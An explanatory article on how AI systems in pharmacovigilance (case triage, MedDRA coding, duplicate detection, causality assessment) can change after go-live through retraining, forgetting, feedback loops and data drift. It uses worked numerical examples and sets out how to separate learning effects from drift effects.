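# Monitoring learning and drift in AI pharmacovigilance systems after go-live

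## Pharmacovigilance work, the AI used in it, and what go-live means

Pharmacovigilance means collecting and assessing information on the harms of medicines to detect and prevent those harms. Clinical trials cannot do this alone because they are too small to show very rare reactions, often leave out vulnerable patients, and may end before slow harms appear (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*). Doctors, pharmacists, patients and companies therefore keep reporting suspected side effects once a medicine is on sale. A record of a suspected side effect in one patient is called a case report, or formally an individual case safety report (ICSR). VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, held 44 million of these reports in January 2026.

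Drug-safety departments and regulators have turned to artificial intelligence because of numbers like these, and the surge in reports during the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns sped up the change, according to the background note of *Working Group XIV* of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). The group, made up of experts from regulators, companies and universities, wrote the main guidance on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). The guidance defines AI broadly enough to include hand-written rules as well as neural networks.

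### One report, step by step

An invented case can illustrate the work. A woman in Lisbon emails the maker of her new blood-pressure tablet. She writes in Portuguese that she blacked out in her kitchen on the third day of taking it and that the hospital kept her overnight.

The company's safety staff work in English, so the email needs translating. CIOMS describes a translation assistant, in use at one pharmaceutical company since 2021, that cut the effort of translating Portuguese by about 30% in its pilot and was later extended to five more languages. Human translators still check every text, and fewer than one in ten needs correcting. The supplier feeds the corrections back into the model at set intervals, so the system keeps learning while in use. If "I blacked out" becomes "I felt faint" in translation, every later step will be based on a milder event than the one that happened.

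Next, someone has to extract the facts from the text: the patient's age and sex, the drug, the event, the dates, and the outcome. For the woman in Lisbon, the most serious omission would be the night in hospital. In a proof of concept that CIOMS also describes, GPT-4 extracted an average of 69.4 data points per case, and staff had to correct 2.4 of them. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where models marked the safety-relevant phrases in case narratives. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses phrases or marks wrong ones, was 0.54 for a small model trained for the job and 0.42 for the general-purpose Llama-4 without such training. The two results do not contradict each other, because the FDA test was stricter: a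 model lost credit for misplacing the start or end of a phrase.

The blackout then needs a code from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which is the international terminology used in drug-safety databases. Each medical concept in MedDRA has a Preferred Term, and Preferred Terms are grouped, through intermediate levels, under broad System Organ Classes such as nervous system disorders. The patient's words could be coded as Syncope or Loss of consciousness. CIOMS warns against automatically scoring a model as wrong when it picks a neighbouring term, because several codes may be acceptable for the same words. Wu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 87 to 90% for ALIGN, a coding system built on large language models, though its makers designed it for old clinical-trial data, which is tidier than patients' emails. Coding the blackout as Dizziness would be a harmful error,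 because a safety scientist who later searched the database for fainting would not find this woman's case.

Under international reporting rules, a case is serious if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. Seriousness affects how quickly the company must send the report to regulators and how soon a physician reads it. For triage, an AI model scores each incoming report, and those with high scores go to the front of the queue. If the model overlooks the overnight stay and gives the Lisbon email a low score, the report waits among accounts of headaches and mild rashes, and the company may miss a deadline. If the tablet has a new and dangerous effect, the first warning of it is also delayed.

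Meanwhile the hospital doctor has reported the same blackout to the national regulator, and a copy of that report reaches the company a week later. A duplicate check compares pairs of reports on details such as age, sex, drug, event and dates, and gives each pair a match score. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of the reports in a database of one million have a duplicate, only one in ten million of the possible pairs is a true duplicate.

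A physician also judges whether the tablet caused the blackout, based on the timing, the patient's other drugs and illnesses, and what happened when she stopped taking it. Assessors use clinical judgement, alone or with a standard tool such as the Naranjo algorithm or the scale of the WHO's Uppsala Monitoring Centre, according to the review protocol *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*. Their verdict helps determine whether the case needs expedited reporting, so a wrong "unrelated" can keep it from being expedited. One research model described in the CIOMS report, trained on 50,000 past cases, found 90% of the drug–event pairs that medical experts had judged related, and the experts agreed with 77.8% of its "related" verdicts. But expert judgement is an inconsistent benchmark, since human assessors fully agree on a yes-or-no causality question in only about 61% of cases, according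 to Wu and colleagues. In their pilot on a single case series, a language model tended to be overconfident in the ambiguous cases, where human reviewers would not commit to an answer.

Once the report is in the database, it feeds signal detection, the search for drug–event pairs that suggest a new causal link or a new side to a known one. Since the late 1990s, organisations have made a first pass with disproportionality analysis, which compares how often an event turns up with one drug and with others. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

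PRR = (share of the drug's reports that mention the event) ÷ (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose the tablet has 400 reports and 4 of them, or 1%, mention fainting, compared with 0.5% of the reports on other drugs. The ratio is 2. If two of the four fainting reports have undetected duplicates, the count becomes 6 in 402 and the ratio rises to about 3. If the duplicate check instead wrongly removes two of the four as copies, 2 reports in 398 remain and the ratio drops to about 1, the value for a drug with no particular association with fainting.

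A missed duplicate distorts a count and can mislead, but an assessor who reads the fainting reports side by side may still notice that two of them describe the same incident. Assessors don't get that chance with a missed serious case, because it sits in the slow queue with a plausible label and no one has a reason to open it.

### Systems already in routine use

Much of the research on these functions has never left the experimental stage. CIOMS does list systems that organisations have adopted for routine work and described in public:

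- VigiBase has automated coding of medicines, duplicate detection and predictive models for signal detection.
- FAERS, the FDA's database of adverse event reports and now part of its Adverse Event Monitoring System, has duplicate detection.
- The Swedish Medical Products Agency has automated triage of case reports, as do some pharmaceutical companies.
- Lareb, the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre, has predictive models for signal detection and a system that screens the scientific literature.

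Companies may depend largely on software vendors' products, about which little is public, so the open record leans towards regulators and international centres.

The system best documented over time is vigiMatch, the duplicate detector that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre runs on VigiBase. The version that Barrett and colleagues call vigiMatch2017 has been in use for more than a decade, and the production system compares about a billion pairs of reports per second. A newer detector, run by a regulator that CIOMS does not name, had screened more than 30 million historical reports by July 2025 and receives about 8,000 new ones a day. People cannot check output on that scale. The regulator plans periodic audits, but when CIOMS described the system, it had no solid quality plan to show that the detector remained as accurate as it was in testing.

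AI is already deployed in pharmacovigilance, but evidence of its benefit is thin. *Artificial intelligence and computational methods in the Asia-Pacific pharmacovigilance landscape* (Kusnadi, Wangge and Perdana, 2026) reviewed 64 studies and found only limited evidence that better text extraction had led to better safety decisions. Of the 14 studies that developed or tested models to predict outcomes for individual patients, 11 had a high risk of bias, partly because they had not tested the models on outside data.

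### Recall, precision, prevalence and threshold

Evaluators use counts to measure how well a function works. In an example with invented figures, specialists have read all 1,000 reports given to the triage model and decided which are serious. Their judgement is the reference label, the answer treated as correct when someone scores the model.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 90 | 60 | 150 |
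| Not flagged | 10 | 840 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a system screens 1,000 reports, 100 of which are relevant, it might flag 150, of which 90 are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant reports that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are relevant, here 90 of 150, or 60%. Prevalence is the share of all reports that are relevant, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

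The model gives each report a score and flags those that reach the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold might catch 7 of the 10 missed cases but add 140 false alarms, which would raise recall to 97% and reduce precision to 33%. CIOMS advises organisations to balance missed cases against false alarms according to the consequences of each. In triage, this favours a low threshold, because a false alarm takes some reading time while a missed case may mean a missed warning. For duplicate detection, a lower threshold makes sense if a person will check every suspected pair, and a higher one if the software automatically removes reports before signal detection.

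Precision also depends on prevalence, so it can change even when the model does not. Suppose the share of serious reports falls from 10% to 5% and the model still distinguishes them from the rest equally well. In 1,000 reports, it now finds 45 of the 50 serious cases and raises about 63 false alarms among the other 950, so precision drops from 60% to 42%.

### Validation, go-live and the time after

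Before release, an organisation validates the function by running the finished model on reports not used in its development and comparing the output with the reference labels. Rule-based software is easier to validate because its results follow from rules that people wrote and understand. Lewis and McCallum (2019), drug-safety specialists at Novartis and Roche, describe scripted acceptance tests for such software in *Utilizing Advanced Technologies to Augment Pharmacovigilance Systems*. For AI, they base validation on how closely the output matches data that people have processed.

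CIOMS says developers should fix their design choices before they first see the reports used for testing, those reports should resemble the ones the system will process, and the evaluation should use thresholds relevant to the intended work. Wu and colleagues think benchmark accuracy alone is not enough, because a machine-written summary can read smoothly and still omit a clinically important detail. They also want experts to check the content and someone to study how reviewers work with the output.

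Go-live is when a validated system starts to handle real reports in routine work. Validation tests one version of a model on one set of past reports, but both the model and the incoming reports can change after go-live. New medicines, vaccination campaigns and new reporting habits change the incoming reports. Specialists call this drift. A dynamic model updates itself from new data. A static model's parameters stay fixed in use, but the model changes when its owners release a new version.

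vigiMatch outperformed rule-based methods in a European research project's evaluation, but Barrett and colleagues describe faults that the evaluation missed and routine use exposed. The software treated a match on a rare drug or event as stronger evidence than a match on a common one, and it based rarity on worldwide reporting rates. In countries with an unusual mix of drugs and events, ordinary reports could therefore look like duplicates. Mass vaccination campaigns caused similar trouble because many similar people receive the same product within a few days.

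For one African country, removing all the suspected duplicates would have cut 19,042 reports to 13,363. A physician examined 15 of the suspected pairs and found no true duplicates. Barrett and colleagues concede that the sample is small, but the tool's precision across VigiBase was 41%, and at that rate fewer than one in a thousand such samples would contain no true duplicates by chance. False alarms on vaccine reports were so common that the centre restricted the tool to drugs. The developers also had to replace the original method of computing the threshold, because the value tended to rise over time.

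CIOMS therefore wants organisations to monitor models in real use. This would be simple for the triage model if specialists still read all 1,000 reports, but the model is meant to spare them that work. Suppose that six months after go-live it flags 108 reports in every 1,000, down from 150. This could be because serious reports have become half as common and the model still finds 90% of them. It could also be because the model now finds only 50 of the 100 serious reports, along with 58 false alarms, while serious reports are as common as ever. Checking only the flagged reports could even make the worse model look better, since precision would be 42% in the first case and 46% in the second. How can an organisation tell, after months of use, whether the function is better or worse than it was at release?

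## How automatic learning changes a system's behaviour

A static model remains the one that passed validation until people check and release a new version. A dynamic model may differ from the validated one within a day, because the software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that turn a report into a score, without human approval. Lewis and McCallum made a similar distinction for drug safety in 2019. They called dynamic systems problematic to implement and validate, and found neither clear regulatory guidance nor a common approach. They gave the modest example of software that assigns case reports to staff according to workload and skill.

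A model that is retrained still counts as static if people check each new version before it handles live reports. For example, a company might retrain its triage model every quarter on recent reports and have specialists test each version before release. CIOMS expects periodic retraining, with quality controls, for any deployed system that has machine-learning components.

### What sets off an automatic update

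A concrete account of dynamic designs comes from the manufacture of medicines. Müller, Keine and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage*, an article in the magazine of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), give four examples. (GMP is good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making medicines.) The software can update the model and put the new version to work:

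- after a set time, such as a night or a month
- after a set number of new data points
- when a performance indicator crosses a threshold
- with every data point

For a triage model, the choice between retraining on a schedule and retraining after a set number of reports matters most when reporting is unusual. With a monthly schedule, one update may use 2,000 reports and the next, during a vaccination campaign, 20,000. If the software instead retrains after every 5,000 reports, the model changes fastest during the campaign, when the incoming reports are least typical.

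Whether a performance threshold is a safer trigger for retraining depends on what the indicator measures. In the earlier triage example, precision fell from 60% to 42% only because serious reports became half as common. A rule that triggers retraining when precision falls below 50% would have replaced the model even though nothing was wrong with it.

A model that learns from every data point no longer has distinct versions. The hospital doctor's report of the Lisbon blackout could get a different score in the afternoon than an identical text would have got that morning. Müller and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to fully trace how such a model behaved at a given time, and recommend saving interim versions.

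They also say that dynamic designs are generally feasible only when retraining needs no outside information. A production line easily meets this condition because its sensors and inspection stations measure the result of each adjustment. Drug safety work doesn't meet it, because the reference labels usually come from specialists. A dynamic triage model therefore has to learn from whatever judgements are made during routine work, such as a reviewer's click on "accept" or "reject".

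### Changes without any retraining

A function's behaviour can also change without its user retraining it. If a company builds on a supplier-hosted language model, the supplier may replace the model with a newer version. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, describes a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology examination questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time.

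That figure probably overstates the effect of the supplier's changes. CIOMS points out that generative models typically give varying answers to the same prompt even when the model has not changed. Measuring how much of the 25.5% is ordinary variation would require repeating the prompts on the same day. But Guan and colleagues also cite a broader comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over time, in which updates meant to improve some abilities seem to have damaged others. GPT-4 became worse at following users' instructions, which would matter to a safety department whose software expects a reply containing only one MedDRA term.

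Editing the prompt, the standing instruction that the company sends to the model with each report, can also change the system's behaviour. Suppose the company uses a prompt to have the model mark a case as serious if the patient went to hospital. Outpatient visits cause too many false alarms, so staff change the condition to "only if the hospital admitted the patient". The woman in Lisbon wrote that the hospital kept her overnight, but she never used the word "admitted". Whether the model still marks her email as serious now depends on whether it treats an overnight stay as an admission, and staff can find that out only by testing her wording.

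Some systems also look up similar past cases and add them to the prompt as examples. The store of examples grows as staff close cases, so the same report can get a different answer in June than in March. A wrongly coded case that enters the store can affect the next similar report within minutes.

Editing a system's prompt or adding to its store doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model remains static. An organisation that monitors only retraining would miss these changes. CIOMS wants organisations to disclose their predefined prompts and, for standard components, the exact version and date of access. With those records, an investigator can at least check whether a change in output coincided with a change in the set-up.

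### One update, step by step

A very small model is enough to show how a correct lesson can cause a new error. The following classifier is invented. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and its threshold for flagging a report as serious is 0.5. It adds a fixed starting value, the bias, to the weights of the words it recognises in the report. The logistic function then turns the sum *z* into the score:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

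A patient reports a mild rash and mentions that she collected the tablets from the hospital pharmacy. The bias is −1.0, "hospital" has a weight of 1.2 and "pharmacy" a weight of 0, so *z* is 0.2 and the score is 0.55. The classifier flags the report. A reviewer rightly marks it as not serious, and the software learns from the correction. It changes the bias, and the weight of every recognised word in the report, by the same amount:

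change = learning rate × (correct answer − score)

The correct answer is 1 for a serious report and 0 for any other. With a learning rate of 0.5, the change is 0.5 × (0 − 0.55), or about −0.275.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.0 | −1.275 |
| Weight of "hospital" | 1.2 | 0.925 |
| Weight of "pharmacy" | 0 | −0.275 |
| Weight of "admitted" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score of the rash report ("hospital", "pharmacy") | 0.55 | 0.35 |
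| Score of a serious report ("admitted", "hospital") | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The update worked on the rash report, which now scores 0.35. But the next patient writes that she was admitted to hospital with chest pain. Before the update, her report would have scored 0.57 and gone to the front of the queue. It now scores 0.44 and waits with the minor cases. The correction and the arithmetic were both right, but the classifier now misses a serious case that it would have caught before.

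This happens because both reports use the word "hospital". The calculation lowers the error on the current report without including other reports that share the same weight. A neural network has millions of shared parameters or more, so the side effects of an update are much harder to predict.

CIOMS gives the example of a simple safeguard, which is to keep a set of inputs with known correct outputs and run them whenever the system changes. A test report containing "admitted" and "hospital" would have exposed this fault immediately. However, the safeguard only covers cases that someone thought to include. If the system updates on every data point, the check would also have to run after every report.

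### What learning can improve

Suppose a specialist does read the chest-pain report and marks it as serious. The software then raises the bias and the weights of "hospital" and "admitted" by 0.28 each. The chest-pain report's score rises to 0.64, and the rash report's score ends at 0.48, just under the threshold. After two corrections, the classifier gets both reports right, which it did not do at go-live. The weight of "admitted" has risen from 0.1 to 0.38, which also makes medical sense.

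One reason to let models learn is that they may improve with real-world data, which CIOMS counts among the potential benefits of machine learning. Another is that never updating a model carries risks, including what Guan and colleagues call knowledge staleness, where the model goes on applying old diagnostic criteria or misses a disease that appeared after its training, as COVID-19 did. A drug-safety model from 2019 would have had no examples of reactions to COVID-19 vaccines.

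Müller and colleagues report the best figures on a dynamic system in the pharmaceutical industry, from a production line that makes plastic syringes around the clock. The raw materials vary from batch to batch, and the machines slowly wear. A set of models learned from the machine data and recommended new settings. Output rose by 5%, and variation in output between shifts fell by 30%.

These gains don't transfer easily to drug safety. The line had no optimisation tool before, so a static model might have achieved some of the same improvement. The factory also kept its automatic inspection of every syringe, which would catch a defect whatever the models recommended, whereas nobody gives every case report a second, independent check. In the small classifier, for example, the second correction depended on a specialist opening a report that the model had just sent to the slow queue.

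### Forgetting what the model once knew

Catastrophic forgetting is the large-scale loss of a model's older abilities when it is trained on new data. Rare categories are the most vulnerable. If a kind of reaction appears in one report in 1,000 and the model retrains on batches of 500 recent reports, about 61% of the batches contain no example of it. Each of those updates can alter the parameters the model uses to recognise the reaction, with no example in the batch to correct the change. Guan and colleagues list rare conditions, disease subtypes and particular groups of patients as likely blind spots, and note that the loss also affects future patients who resemble the forgotten cases.

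Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on biomedical text in *MedCL-Bench*. They used ten public datasets, including one of patients' drug reviews and one on drug interactions, and limited each to 1,000 training examples. They trained T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters, on one dataset after another, and after each stage retested it on every dataset it had already learned. They repeated this in eight orders and compared ordinary training with methods meant to prevent forgetting.

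| Training method | Average accuracy on all ten datasets at the end |
|---|---|
| One dataset after another, no protection | 19–36% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing important parameters | 41–56% |
| The same, mixing in five stored examples from each earlier dataset | 58–64% |
| Separate small add-on modules, with the original parameters frozen | 72–73% |
| All ten datasets together | 75–77% |

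Without protection, accuracy on the earlier datasets dropped by an average of 32 to 58 percentage points between when the model learned them and the end of the sequence. The same model with the same data finished at 19% in one order of datasets and 36% in another. In live use, nobody chooses the order, because it depends on which reports arrive.

The model retained its performance best on question answering and on naming the relation between two terms, and worst on a task in which an article can have several overlapping topic labels. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which gave credit only when the whole set of labels was right. Even so, MedDRA coding looks more like the labelling task than the other two, because a case report often needs several terms.

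The experiment is harsher than most real updates, because a triage model keeps doing one task while the mix of reports changes, rather than switching from drug reviews to gene–disease relations. The models Zeng and colleagues tested were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters. In a shorter run of one order, unprotected training ended at 23% with T5-base and 41% with a newer model of 600 million parameters, and many of the methods did better again with 4 billion.

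In their experiments, mixing in stored examples took roughly four to nine times as much computing as unprotected training, while learning all ten datasets together took two to six times as much and gave the best accuracy. An organisation that has kept its old labelled reports may therefore do better to retrain on everything than to train on new datasets one at a time. The trade-off between computing and accuracy could differ for a real archive, which is far bigger than ten sets of 1,000.

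Other recent work found no forgetting. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help* (2026) reports on language models trained further on German clinical text. On German tests of general knowledge, science questions, arithmetic and everyday reasoning, the adapted models did as well as the originals, and in several cases slightly better.

The two results are compatible. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to give specific labels and then trained it on different labels, whereas the German project tested whether a model kept its broad abilities after further training on text from one field. A good score on general knowledge doesn't show whether the model still recognises a rare liver reaction. Testing that requires enough reports of the reaction, and a safety department has few of them.

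### Recent reports and wrong corrections

Müller and colleagues warn that a model that continually takes in new data may shift unexpectedly and overemphasise recent events. This problem is milder than forgetting. Suppose a company retrains its triage model each month on the latest 10,000 reports, of which about 30 normally describe liver failure. During a vaccination campaign, 8,000 of the 10,000 reports concern the vaccine, and none of those mentions liver failure. The other 2,000 include about six cases. The new version has a fifth of the usual liver failure examples to learn from, although liver failure is no rarer among patients on other drugs.

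The campaign also changes how the model interprets the words in a report. From thousands of reports of fever and a sore arm after vaccination, nearly all of them harmless, the model learns to treat fever as a sign of a minor case. But for a patient on a drug that suppresses the immune system, fever can be the first sign of a dangerous infection. A longer training window would weaken this effect but slow the model's response when a new medicine really does change the reports, so any setting is a compromise between stability and speed of learning.

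Automatic learning also treats every correction as true. Suppose the small classifier has its original weights and a reviewer wrongly marks the report with "admitted" and "hospital" as not serious. The software lowers the bias and both weights by 0.29. The weight for "admitted" goes from 0.1 to −0.19, so the word now counts as evidence that a case is *not* serious. A reviewer's mistake would normally affect one patient's report, but this one affects every later report containing "admitted" until enough correct labels reverse the change.

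Reviewers' random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of reports, but the errors they share don't. If most reviewers accept the software's suggestion to code a blackout as "dizziness" because the queue is long, the model is trained on the same error many times. How carefully reviewers check suggestions therefore affects later versions of the model as well as the current case. In causality assessment, where human assessors often disagree, the model may partly learn the tendencies of whichever assessors handled the reports.

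### When output becomes training data

When a reviewer accepts the software's suggestion, the model's output becomes a label for its next round of training. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of such effects, describes a model feedback loop in which decisions based on a model's earlier predictions shape the data that people later use to train or validate it. The effects may become visible only after the model has been in use for some time.

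This can distort both training and testing, as the example of the triage model from the previous section, which missed 10 of 100 serious reports, illustrates. Suppose specialists read only the flagged reports, and the database records all the others as not serious by default. The next version then trains on 10 serious reports labelled as not serious. If the company also tests the original model against this database, measured recall is 100% because the model found all 90 reports recorded as serious, although true recall is still 90%.

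CIOMS warns of a "vicious circle" in which AI-generated information becomes part of the reference standard for later models because nobody recorded where it came from. It therefore asks drug-safety staff to state whether AI contributed to data. Without that record, a later developer cannot tell a physician's own judgement from an AI suggestion that the physician accepted without checking.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what happens when such a loop runs without new human text. They first trained a language model on real clinical documents, including 216,307 radiology reports. They then trained a new model only on the first model's output, and so on for four generations. Each generation started from the original general-purpose model, so the damage came from the data and not from the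 accumulated forgetting that Zeng and colleagues measured.

The vocabulary of the radiology reports shrank from 12,078 different words to about 200. Pneumonia and other common findings still appeared, but mass, nodule and fracture disappeared from the sampled reports.

In another part of the study, the models described real chest X-rays but learned their wording from reports written by the previous generation of models. The rate at which they reported no acute findings despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Monitoring report length or invented findings would not have revealed the problem, because the reports stayed about 68 words long and the rate of invented findings held steady at around 20%. A triage model with this fault would make the queue look less urgent than it was.

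Some of the paper's figures conflict, so the overall direction is more trustworthy than any single number. The paper puts the detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, at 30% by the fourth generation, but says elsewhere that the models reported a pneumothorax in 95% of all images. The design is also extreme, because no drug-safety department would train a model for four generations without any human text. Mixing in real reports reduced the damage, and larger shares helped more. With a quarter real reports, the vocabulary still fell to 43 words, or to 93 when the researchers filtered the synthetic text for quality.

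*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining a deployed model on data shaped by its own output can make it more useful while also amplifying its biases. Suppose human coders choose Syncope for "I blacked out" 60% of the time and Loss of consciousness 40% of the time. A model that always picks the likelier code will choose Syncope every time. If people and the model each supply half of the next training set, Syncope's share of the codes for that phrase rises to 80%. A scientist looking at the database may see syncope cases increasing when only the coding has changed. The paper finds that these feedback loops are more stable when the model's outputs keep the proportions of the data it learned from, here 60 to 40.

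*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) offers a more hopeful theory, that repeated retraining need not amplify a model's errors or end in collapse. Under its mathematical assumptions, retraining homes in on factors in the outcomes that don't depend on the model, even if they are weak compared with the model's own influence.

Suppose the share of reports that a database records as serious is 5% plus half the share the current model predicts, and each new model predicts whatever share the database last recorded. If the first model predicts 30%, later models predict 20%, 15% and 12.5%, eventually settling at 10%. They would settle there from any starting point, because the 5% does not depend on the model's predictions. Without the 5%, the predictions would go from 30% to 15% to 7.5% and continue towards zero.

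The experiment by He and colleagues resembles the second sequence, since nothing from outside entered the loop. A drug-safety system therefore depends on how much independent information it keeps receiving. It can get some from hospital discharge letters, follow-up calls to patients, and specialists who code a sample of reports without seeing the model's suggestion, but it gets very little from a user's click to accept a suggestion.

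### Small changes that add up

Most updates to a working system are small, and a check that compares each version with the one before it may pass them all. Suppose a company accepts an update if recall falls by no more than one percentage point, and each monthly update lowers recall by 0.8 points. Every update passes, but after a year recall has fallen from 90% to 80.4%, and the system misses almost 20 in every 100 serious reports instead of 10.

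The company might not notice the monthly losses. If it tests each version on a fresh sample of 500 serious reports, chance alone typically moves a recall of 90% by about 1.3 points either way, which is more than a monthly drop of 0.8 points. The decline becomes clear only when the company compares the current version with one from many months earlier.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment outside medicine in which language models generated their own training material from new passages of text and trained on one passage after another, with no special protection against forgetting. Their performance on the earlier passages declined gradually as the number of updates grew.

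Overall recall can also stay the same while the kinds of reports the model misses change. At go-live, the model might miss 10 of every 100 serious reports, spread across hospital stays, life-threatening events and lasting disabilities. A year later it may still miss 10, but they could be all the disability cases. Recall is 90% on both dates, but a drug that causes permanent nerve damage would go unnoticed for longer.

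Müller and colleagues therefore recommend retesting the model periodically and reviewing its full history of changes, since changes over several versions may together cause it to shift or misbehave. In the example, the company could also compare every update with the go-live version and allow a total loss of three points. The fourth update would then fail, with a cumulative loss of 3.2 points. This works only if the company has kept the go-live version and can still run it. If a supplier hosts the model, it may already have withdrawn that version.

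## Drift, and how it is told apart from the effects of learning

A company that has kept the go-live version of its model can still misjudge an update, because the reports change as well as the model. A triage model unchanged since validation may lose recall when a new product brings unfamiliar reports, and a badly retrained model may look better than it is because the reports have become easier to triage.

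The usual terms do not separate the causes of a change in performance. CIOMS uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs to a deployed model. Its glossary entry for "model drift (concept drift)" covers any change in performance over time, for better or worse, so it would include the result of a bad update. Separating the causes requires limiting "drift" to a change in the reports or in their correct answers, whether or not performance suffers.

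### Changes in reports, prevalence and right answers

Here x is a report as the model receives it, and y is the right answer, such as "serious" or "not serious". P(x) is how common each kind of report is. P(y) is how common each answer is, so for triage it gives the prevalence of serious cases. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is how often each answer is right for reports with the same content.

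A product launch mainly changes P(x). When a company starts selling a drug for teenagers, reports arrive with a new drug name, younger patients and complaints about missed school. An overnight hospital stay still makes a case serious, so P(y|x) stays the same. Guan and colleagues call this covariate shift. The model may do worse on the new reports because it was trained on few like them.

P(y) would change if a partner company that used to forward all its reports began holding back half of the non-serious ones, picked at random. In the earlier triage example, the 100 serious reports would still arrive, but only 450 of the 900 others would, raising prevalence from 10% to 18%. The serious and non-serious reports would each read as they did before, which is the condition for what Guan and colleagues call label shift. Recall would stay at 90%, while precision would again change with prevalence,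 rising from 60% to 75%.

A surge of mostly harmless vaccine reports changes the prevalence less cleanly, because it also changes what a typical non-serious report looks like.

A dictionary revision or a new reporting convention changes P(y|x), which Guan and colleagues call concept shift. Suppose a company decides in June that a night in an emergency department counts as a hospital stay even without formal admission. If two patients sent identical emails describing such a night, one in May and one in June, only the June case would be serious. A static model would still classify the June case as non-serious. CIOMS warns that revised terminologies, updated conventions or a move from medicines to vaccines may require a different model architecture rather than just retraining the existing model.

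The three quantities depend on one another:

P(y) = sum of P(y|x) × P(x) over all kinds of report

Prevalence therefore cannot change unless the mix of reports or the relation between reports and answers changes. In the partner company's case, suppose the word "fainted" appears in 40% of serious reports and 10% of the others. Before the change, 40 of the 130 reports with that word were serious, or 31%. Afterwards, 40 of 85 were serious, or 47%. So P(y|x) changed for these reports, although nobody revised a definition and patients wrote the same way as before.

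*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in prevalence as a cause of concept drift, while Guan and colleagues treat them as a separate type of drift. Two monitoring teams could therefore give the same change in prevalence different names and both be right.

Real events also tend to combine several changes. Dolin and colleagues point out that a test for covariate shift assumes P(y|x) has stayed the same, and that checking this assumption usually requires labels for the new reports. When the inputs change too, a detected difference is hard to attribute to concept drift alone.

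### A publicised side effect

Suppose a television programme reports that a blood-pressure tablet can cause hair loss, an effect that the package leaflet has listed for years. In the month before the broadcast, 8 of the 400 reports about the tablet mentioned hair loss. In the month after, 48 of 440 did. The tablet is as harmful as before, and the same kinds of patients take it. What kind of drift is this?

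For triage, the rise in hair loss reports is covariate shift, because these reports have become more common but a given report is as serious as it would have been a month earlier. If 40 reports are serious in both months, the larger total lowers the prevalence of serious reports from 10% to 9%. The correct codes also stay the same, since "my hair comes out in handfuls" still means Alopecia.

Causality assessment is different because P(y|x) changes. Suppose the tablet caused the hair loss in 4 of the 8 earlier reports but in only 8 of the 40 extra ones, because many of the extra reports came from viewers who were losing hair anyway and made the connection after watching the programme. The share of hair loss reports in which the tablet was the cause then falls from 50% (4 of 8) to 25% (12 of 48). Two reports with the same wording now have different chances of describing a true reaction, depending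 on the month.

The broadcast therefore causes covariate shift for one function and concept shift for another, so an organisation has to classify drift separately for each function. It also distorts signal detection. If 1% of reports on other drugs mention hair loss, the proportional reporting ratio rises from 2 to about 11, although the risk to patients has not changed.

Drug safety is especially vulnerable to this kind of drift because most reporting is voluntary. CIOMS notes that reporting practices vary over time, between organisations and between types of reporter. These practices affect which events people report, what information they include and how it is coded.

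### Splitting a change in recall

Naming the kind of drift does not show how much of a change in performance it caused. To work that out, write R(f, P) for the recall of model f on reports P, where P now includes both the reports and their right answers. The go-live version is f₀ and the current version is fₜ. P₀ and Pₜ are the reports at go-live and now. The company observes

R(fₜ, Pₜ) − R(f₀, P₀)

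Both the model and the reports differ between the two terms, so nobody can tell from the result which of them was responsible. The missing quantity is R(f₀, Pₜ), the recall that the go-live version would have on today's reports. Subtracting it and adding it back leaves the total unchanged and divides it in two:

- learning effect = R(fₜ, Pₜ) − R(f₀, Pₜ)
- drift effect = R(f₀, Pₜ) − R(f₀, P₀)

The learning effect is the difference in performance between two models on the same reports, while the drift effect is the difference in one model's performance between two sets of reports. To separate the two effects, the company stores the go-live version as a frozen comparator and runs it on current reports without using its output in routine work.

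In an invented example, recall has fallen from 0.92 at go-live to 0.90. The meaning of the fall depends entirely on the comparator's score:

| | Comparator scores 0.84 | Comparator scores 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning effect | 0.90 − 0.84 = +0.06 | 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 |
| Drift effect | 0.84 − 0.92 = −0.08 | 0.95 − 0.92 = +0.03 |
| Observed change | −0.02 | −0.02 |

If the comparator scores 0.84, the reports have become harder and the updates have recovered most of the lost recall. Going back to the go-live version would miss another 6 of every 100 serious reports. If the comparator scores 0.95, the reports have become easier and the updates have lowered recall, so going back would find 5 more of every 100. A chart of recall over time would show the same small dip in both cases.

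In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and their FDA colleagues propose nearly the same split for medical devices whose models change in steps. They define "learning" as the new version's gain over the previous one on the current test data. They define "potential" as the drop in the previous version's score from the old test data to the new, so it is the drift effect with the sign reversed. They call it potential because a drop leaves room for an update to improve on the old model.

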